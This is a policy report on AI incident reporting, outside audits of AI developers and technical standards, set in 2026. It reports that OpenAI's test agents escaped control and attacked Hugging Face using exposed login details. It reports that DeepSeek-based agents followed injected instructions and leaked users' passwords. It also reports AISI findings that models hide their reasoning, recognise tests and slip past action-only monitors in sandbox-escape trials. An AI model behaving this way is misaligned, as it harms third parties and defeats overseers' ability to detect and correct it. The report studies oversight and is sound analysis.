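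Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at the company, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

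OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### The autumn attacks

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but no more original, and judged that good security practice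 would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

Many of the Japanese breaches probably involved AI, but the number of reports does not show how many. A victim usually sees only what an attacker did to its systems, and skilled people with ordinary software can leave traces like those of an attack that used AI. One break-in at a shared supplier can also raise the number of reports by obliging each of its clients to file one, and news of attacks may prompt companies to check their systems and find older breaches. A rate nearly eight times the usual one is hard to explain by better reporting alone,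 especially as the NCSC saw a rise over the same period, but how much of the rise is due to AI remains uncertain.

Even Hugging Face, which knows much more about AI than most victims do, could not identify the model that attacked it. It learned which model it was because OpenAI had its own records and came forward. A criminal running a downloaded model on rented or stolen hardware will not come forward, and the model's developer has no records of the attack.

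### What a report can do when nobody can withdraw the model

After the July attack, OpenAI could shut down the research model that caused it. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the model, and it locked the weights away. When attackers use an open-weight model, a report cannot lead to such a shutdown, but it can still help potential victims adapt.

The most direct use of an incident report is to repair the flaws that an attack exposed. JFrog makes the software behind the service that OpenAI's agents took over, so OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test the repairs. Any organisation that installs the repaired version is safer from attacks that use those flaws, whether by AI agents or people. One repair was not enough in this case, because within days of OpenAI reporting a flaw on 6 July, the agents were exploiting another in the same product.

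A report can also warn people who have not yet noticed any harm. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, with login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and it promised to notify the services' owners. Such warnings are most useful in the first hours or days, so a short early notice is more useful than a complete account a month later. But early notices contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets involved. New York's law allows developers to amend a report for this reason.

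Reports also help other defenders prepare. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It advised other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

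Finally, reports can improve estimates of risk. OpenAI warned in August that open-weight models would soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the attack. If open models continue to lag closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI found in cybersecurity, they would reach that level between November 2026 and February 2027, or somewhat later because the research model was ahead of what the public could use. A regulator can see whether breaches increase as such models appear only if it has already been counting them in a consistent way.

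### What aviation and ransomware suggest about the objections

The most common objection to incident reporting is that most incidents go unreported, and evidence from cybersecurity supports it. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded money to release them, and found that only about 20 per cent of the gang's victims had contacted law enforcement. According to California's figures, OpenAI disclosed about a third of its incidents. Underreporting is a serious problem for estimating how common attacks are, because the victims who report may differ from those who don't. It matters less for repairing flaws, since one good report is enough to get a flaw fixed.

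Even complete reports give only the number of incidents, not how many times one could have happened. Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights take off, but nobody knows how many times people run AI agents or how many attacks fail. NASA, which runs the United States' voluntary reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, warns that the system's reports cannot show how common a problem is.

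Developers could supply the missing total for their own tests. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack. If 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the share was between about 0.7 and 7 per cent. With the exact total, a regulator could calculate the share and compare it with the share in later tests. California and New York could get such totals by adding one question to their forms. Victims can't supply an equivalent total, so the Japanese count will always need other evidence, such as estimates of how many attacks a security company blocks.

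Fear of legal trouble is a more serious obstacle, and events after July gave developers reason for it. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and California sued in November. METR's investigators wrote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

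Aviation deals with this by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish. American pilots did not trust a reporting system run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. California partly separates the two roles by sending reports to an emergency agency, though the attorney general can also receive and share them.

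An AI law could adopt the same bargain for near misses in testing. The bargain should not cover incidents like the July attack, which harmed another company, or excuse a developer for misleading the public. California's complaint relies partly on the difference between 80 incidents and 27, so a company that disclosed every incident would avoid that allegation, though it could still face a claim that its testing was reckless.

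Reports can also fail because nobody acts on them. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach chart and nearly hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. OpenAI's handling of the May observation was a similar failure within a single company. A legal duty to report to the state would not have corrected it, because the people who understood what was happening would not have filed the report.

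Cybersecurity offers a model for how government can act on incident reports. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date. A report that leads to a new entry therefore gives hundreds of offices a specific flaw to fix. California's law requires nothing comparable after a report arrives. The officials who receive it need enough expertise to recognise a flaw that others share, and the authority to warn them quickly.

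### When more people can run the same agents

Incident reports are about events rather than computing power, but the AI laws require them only from developers whose models meet a compute test. If training a model with the abilities of OpenAI's agents took a tenth of the compute, a new one could come in below those thresholds, and its developer would have no duty to report. The leading developers would still have to report, and their reports are the best early warning of what cheaper models will do later. Reporting also depends on developers noticing incidents and admitting to them, and a developer that has published a model's weights may never learn how people use it.

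Organisations that use AI report what an agent did in its everyday work. No compute threshold applies to them, so a tenfold fall in compute would not exclude any of them. Their reports would become more important, because more organisations would run open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer can see a failure. But most such reports are voluntary, and they require a company to keep good logs and admit that its own software caused harm. This is the largest gap in the present rules. Requiring a report only when an agent harms someone outside the organisation would fill part of this gap without making companies report every mistake, though nobody can expect a report from a user who is deliberately attacking others.

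Victims' reports remain useful however far capability spreads, because they describe the damage and so cover attacks regardless of how much compute the attacker's model took to train. If that compute falls tenfold, there may be many more attacks and therefore many more reports, which the authority has to sort fast enough to warn the next target. Japan's regulator received more reports in 16 days than it used to receive in four months. Victims have to notice the breach and be willing to report it, but neither the attacker nor the model's developer has to cooperate. The reports seldom reveal which model, if any, the attacker used.

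## Outside audits of AI developers and models

A developer can't file an incident report about a problem it has overlooked. An outside auditor can look for problems before they cause harm, and doesn't have to take the developer's word. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work in their offices. The European Commission also gained the power that year to demand access to models. Government laboratories also test Chinese models without asking permission, because the developers have published the weights.

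### Testing a model and examining a company

An auditor with paid access to a model can set it tasks and record how often it succeeds, refuses or misbehaves. With the weights, the auditor can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, study its internal calculations and repeat the test a year later on an identical copy. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that good surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who tests only the model may misjudge the agent built on it.

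A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better prompts or more computing time might have worked. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A company that runs the model a million times a day could still have about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

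An auditor of an AI company examines what people there do with its models, including who can use an unreleased model, which uses the monitoring software covers, and what happens after an alert. The auditor can learn this only from internal records and employees, so the company has to consent or a law has to compel it to cooperate.

OpenAI has arranged outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered abilities including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late. Apollo points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that the danger depends as much on the company's controls as on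 the model.

METR tried a company-level assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from agents the companies were running internally, whether or not customers would ever use them.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

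On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. METR can see this material and publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

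METR had by then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

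METR's audit examined Anthropic as a company and involved almost no testing of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Some of the audit's most useful evidence was the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Product launches alone would not have revealed the models that the company used but never sold.

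METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic claimed that AI had made its research considerably faster but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

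An earlier review had a more direct effect. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Outsiders can check very little of the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. His reason is believable, since a detailed account of what speeds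 up Anthropic's research would be valuable to its rivals. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full version, without publishing it, and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

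| Evaluator | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |
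| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on each further request for access. It can also review Transluce's report in advance and ask Transluce to redact non-public information. But Transluce controls the rest of the text, can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

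Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it would tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo is restricted differently and can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but it may also keep Apollo from publishing an employee's account of something no document records, such as colleagues ignoring an alert. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right to say that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Researchers at a group called Nightingale said the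 limits might prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes disclosure periods, and the company can ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay is useful if a report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about how the company supervises its models, especially when it may replace those models within months.

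Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since four capable organisations will see things no outsider has seen before, but only within limits that OpenAI set.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following with the administration's AI task force:

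| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

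The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to criticise a draft, or could find that the company has already set itself an easy test. OpenAI says its November pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord, so a company may be able to meet the audit requirement with short projects on subjects it helped to choose.

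The signatories include several of the strongest American developers but neither Microsoft nor Amazon. No Chinese developer signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the US government was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until the accord has legal force, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's goodwill. That may be enough to get six companies with government contracts and pending export licences to comply, but it would matter little to a developer that needs nothing from the government.

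### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. If the documents don't show whether the company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model without the company's consent, appoint outside experts to help, and require access that may include source code. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

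Refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

The AI Office is better able to compel companies than to examine them. It has 36 evaluation staff, about one for each model that Epoch AI counted above the systemic-risk threshold in 2025. That might be enough for routine document checks, but it would not be enough for work like METR's at Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks mainly on one question.

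The unit can manage by concentrating on a few large companies, which have European customers to lose and staff in Europe who respond to its requests. A small foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe has much less to fear. The Commission might fine it but struggle to collect, and an order to withdraw the model would not affect copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

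The voluntary arrangements rely on the same few companies. They are practical because few organisations can afford to train a leading model and those organisations want to appear responsible, although none of the arrangements mentions chips or FLOP.

### Testing models that anyone can download

Auditors can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

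The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The gap in security was wider. When testers used a common technique for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow hidden instructions that tried to divert them from the user's task. In this simulated test, some agents sent fraudulent emails or gave away their users' passwords.

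CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so a reader might suspect CAISI of choosing tests that favour American companies. Open weights partly address this concern because DeepSeek or a university in another country can run the public tests on the same files and publish a correction. Nobody outside CAISI can repeat its private tests exactly, but keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

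A government can also test a model to check its developer's claims. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, the company said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI tested the model and estimated the gap at about eight months.

A university could easily afford to repeat such tests. At the prices reported by AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, a thousand simulated cyberattacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200.

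However, a finding about open weights does not oblige anyone to act. CAISI can report that a DeepSeek model follows malicious instructions, but it cannot make DeepSeek retrain the model or make users replace it. The results still help people who are deciding whether and how to use the model. A bank can decide not to give an agent built on it access to the bank's email, and a cloud company can add a filter before offering the model to customers. Defenders can also use the results to learn what attackers can now download.

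The result applies only to the version CAISI tested. Anyone can cheaply remove a downloaded model's refusals, so the copies that criminals use may comply with requests that the tested version refused. Findings about a model's abilities are more likely to hold for modified copies, because people who modify a model can add abilities but seldom have a reason to remove them.

An auditor also learns little about a company from its open weights. The weights don't show whether the company is using a stronger model internally, how it protects unreleased weights, or what it did when its own tests found a problem. Outsiders know far more about what Moonshot's published models can do than about how the company operates.

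### Models that are harder to monitor

Many audits depend on reading a model's written reasoning. An agent that means to cheat often writes down its plan, and METR could explain the Hugging Face attack partly because the agents had recorded their reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI warns that this evidence is getting weaker. The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

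AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Monitoring actions therefore cannot fully replace reading an agent's visible reasoning, and AISI says no other method can yet.

Some of the 2026 audits are more exposed to this than others. One of Apollo's four questions at OpenAI is whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine safeguards would be detectable, and the answer could change with the next model. Access to unedited reasoning was also one of the main things Transluce negotiated. A test of whether an agent can break into a simulated network doesn't depend on the model's stated reasoning, because the result is visible. The same is true of a check of who had permission to use a model.

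A related problem is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, in which case more trials of the same kind add false confidence. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem by studying records of ordinary use inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Goodfire examines a model's internal calculations, which may eventually reveal information missing from the model's written output. Anyone can try this on models with open weights, so progress doesn't depend entirely on access to closed models.

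These difficulties arise because models are improving, not because capability is spreading. But if open models stay a few months behind closed ones, testers of downloadable models should soon see the same behaviour.

### Whether the auditors are independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff members. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

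METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepts free use of the company's models. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice, in May over whether a report supported its conclusion and in November over the warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR's staff are willing to criticise the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so neither dispute threatened a major product. A finding that would delay a valuable model by six months would test that willingness more.

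The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR's evaluators depend on Anthropic's continued permission. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but those examiners come from government agencies that a bank cannot expel.

Auditors can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. A common fund would address most of these problems if every large developer paid into it and someone else chose the auditor. Anthropic plans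 to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### Too few auditors and no agreed pass mark

The same few organisations do much of the outside auditing. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is partnering with AISI, and gives technical help to the AI Office. If it withdrew from one of these roles, few experienced organisations could replace it.

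Keeping a team the size of METR's at Anthropic permanently inside each of the accord's six companies would take about 15 people. Covering sixty companies would take about 150, all with rare skills and all people the companies also want to hire. AI agents can read records much faster than people can, and METR used them heavily after the Hugging Face attack, but found that they were often unreliable. For now, agents let auditors examine more evidence but don't replace experts. Large consulting firms can supply people more quickly, though those people may need time to learn how a model can mislead its testers.

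Auditors also lack an agreed standard. A financial auditor can check accounts against published rules, while METR had to judge an early warning threshold that Anthropic wrote. Precise thresholds are hard to apply even when everyone is honest. METR's main benchmark analysis found that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law took effect when the rate of progress doubled, the company and its auditor could disagree about whether it applied, even using the same data.

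Supporters of audits can reply that a report is useful without a pass mark. METR's finding gave legislators a rough idea of how fast Anthropic was moving, which they could not have got from its products. But if an audit is supposed to stop a release, someone must decide beforehand what result would stop it. Otherwise, the company can read an unfavourable report and release the model anyway.

### If ten times as many companies could train the model

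The answers to the three questions differ for each kind of audit.

| Kind of audit | What it takes hold of | After a tenfold fall in compute | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | A model on its developer's servers | Each new developer has to grant suitable access | The developer's, unless a law compels it |
| Examining a company | Records, staff and internal use | Leading companies remain covered, while most newcomers have no auditor | The company's and its employees' |
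| Testing open weights | A published file | More models need testing, but each is as accessible as before | Nobody's, if the tester has the hardware |

As more companies acquire a given ability, embedded evaluators will cover a smaller share of the companies that have it. Sixty developers would not all invite METR in, and METR could not send people to all of them. Evaluators would still be valuable at the leading companies, where new abilities and kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear first, if they can publish enough for others to learn from.

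The AI Office could in principle compel all sixty, since its basic powers cover every general-purpose model on the European market. But an equally capable model trained with a tenth of the compute might fall below the threshold for systemic-risk duties. The office would also need many more evaluators, or a good way to choose which companies to examine.

Auditors can still test open-weight models however many developers there are. A laboratory like AISI could run the same tests on every important new release and warn hospitals, banks and software makers about what it finds. The laboratory could not stop anyone from using the model, so the value of the warning would depend on how quickly those organisations improved their defences.

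## Technical and management standards

When METR examined Anthropic, it had no outside standard to compare the company's warning threshold with. A standard is a document, published by a recognised body, that sets out how experts have agreed to make, test or manage something. A technical standard might specify which events an AI system has to record in its log. A management standard covers how an organisation works, such as who approves a new AI tool and what staff do when it fails. Standards rarely mention computing power, so the same standard can apply to a company that trains its own models and to a clinic that downloads a model.

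### How a voluntary text gains force

The main standards bodies, ISO and IEC internationally and CEN and CENELEC in Europe, are private organisations. Their members are mostly national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities, public authorities and consumer groups. None of the four can punish a company for ignoring a standard, so a standard has force only if someone with power over the company cares whether the company follows it.

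EU law can make it easier for companies to prove compliance if they follow a standard. The Commission asks a standards body to work out the technical details of a legal requirement, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that products following this "harmonised" standard meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in some other way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

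A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a different reward, a legal defence. Companies can use this defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially follow a recognised framework for AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Customers and insurers can also push companies to meet a standard. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts. The certificate covers five basic security measures, including prompt software updates, and many small British firms that obtain it also get cyber insurance. Private customers can write the same requirement into their contracts, and their suppliers can pass it on to subcontractors.

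Courts may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, but following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant. In 1928 two American tugboats lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugs carried radios, but an appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A hospital sued over an AI tool could likewise lose despite having a certificate of compliance with a standard.

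### Europe's late standards

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of the underlying model. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery. The legal requirements are broad. For instance, a provider must manage its system's risks and make sure that people can oversee it. Companies were counting on harmonised standards for the details of how to meet these requirements.

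The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The Commission has said that its February 2025 review of the drafts found problems with their level of detail, coherence and scope.

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that late standards could skip the members' final vote if an earlier consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saves time, but comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so a standard could gain legal effect with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

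The first standard to be finished was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it is for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still unfinished.

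By then the EU had postponed the rules themselves. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The rules for most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

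The Commission had wanted to tie the deadlines to the readiness of the standards and other support, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they don't reward companies for working slowly on standards they help to write. But the rules may take effect before the standards are ready. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes as long over it as it took over EN 18286, the standard will gain legal effect around the start of September, three months before companies have to comply.

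Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU has only postponed high-risk rules that she considers too demanding. The delay also means that someone whom a faulty recruitment program rejects in 2027 will have fewer protections than under the original law.

### Who writes the European standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the drafting of the standards. The Commission replied that industry has the necessary expertise and is the standards' main user. It also said that, according to a questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the drafting committee.

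The questionnaire is weak evidence of balance. The committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert, and a company that pays several people to attend every meeting can have more influence than a larger number of part-time volunteers. The EU does fund some of the other participants, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which receives an average of €1.37 million a year for work on standards of all kinds. A small-business group leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that she still wanted the process to be more open. Publishing the experts' employers would be an easy first step.

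### The code of practice for general-purpose models

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The first standard for high-risk systems took legal effect almost three and a half years after the first request for such standards. At that pace, a request made now would produce a standard in 2030. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about fortyfold by then.

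Developers can instead sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. By August, more than 20 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and no Chinese developer had signed. Signatories do not get the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

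A small developer can meet the requirements of the code's transparency and copyright chapters, which are to fill in a form about its model and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. The safety and security chapter, which also contains the incident-reporting deadlines, applies only to models with systemic risk, mainly those above the EU's compute threshold. Developers of these models have to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, protect the models' weights and usually bring in outside evaluators.

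A small developer would struggle with much of this chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one part, which requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large developer can assign the four responsibilities to a board committee, product managers, a risk department and internal auditors, respectively. In a company of eight, the person who builds the model may also have to check it. The report takes into account the EU principle of proportionality, which should allow simpler arrangements, but these may leave nobody independent enough to object.

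### Standards for any organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can certify that it has done so.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics but does not lead to a certificate. Under its four functions, an organisation governs its use of AI through policies and clear roles, maps where it uses AI and whom that affects, measures the risks, and manages them in order of importance. A bank could apply the framework to a chatbot it rents from OpenAI or to an open-weight model on its own server.

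This flexibility makes both texts durable, but it also limits what compliance with them proves. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A recruitment firm could therefore manage its risk of losing customers well and still treat applicants unfairly.

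General standards also say little about new technology, and specific ones take time to write. As a government agency, NIST can work faster than an international committee. It published a supplement on generative AI nine months after the president ordered one. In February 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, began an initiative on industry standards, open protocols and security research for AI agents. Another part of NIST proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they can access. NIST has also been adapting federal agencies' mandatory security controls to cover agents that work alone or in groups. Such controls would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI's agents used login details that someone had left exposed.

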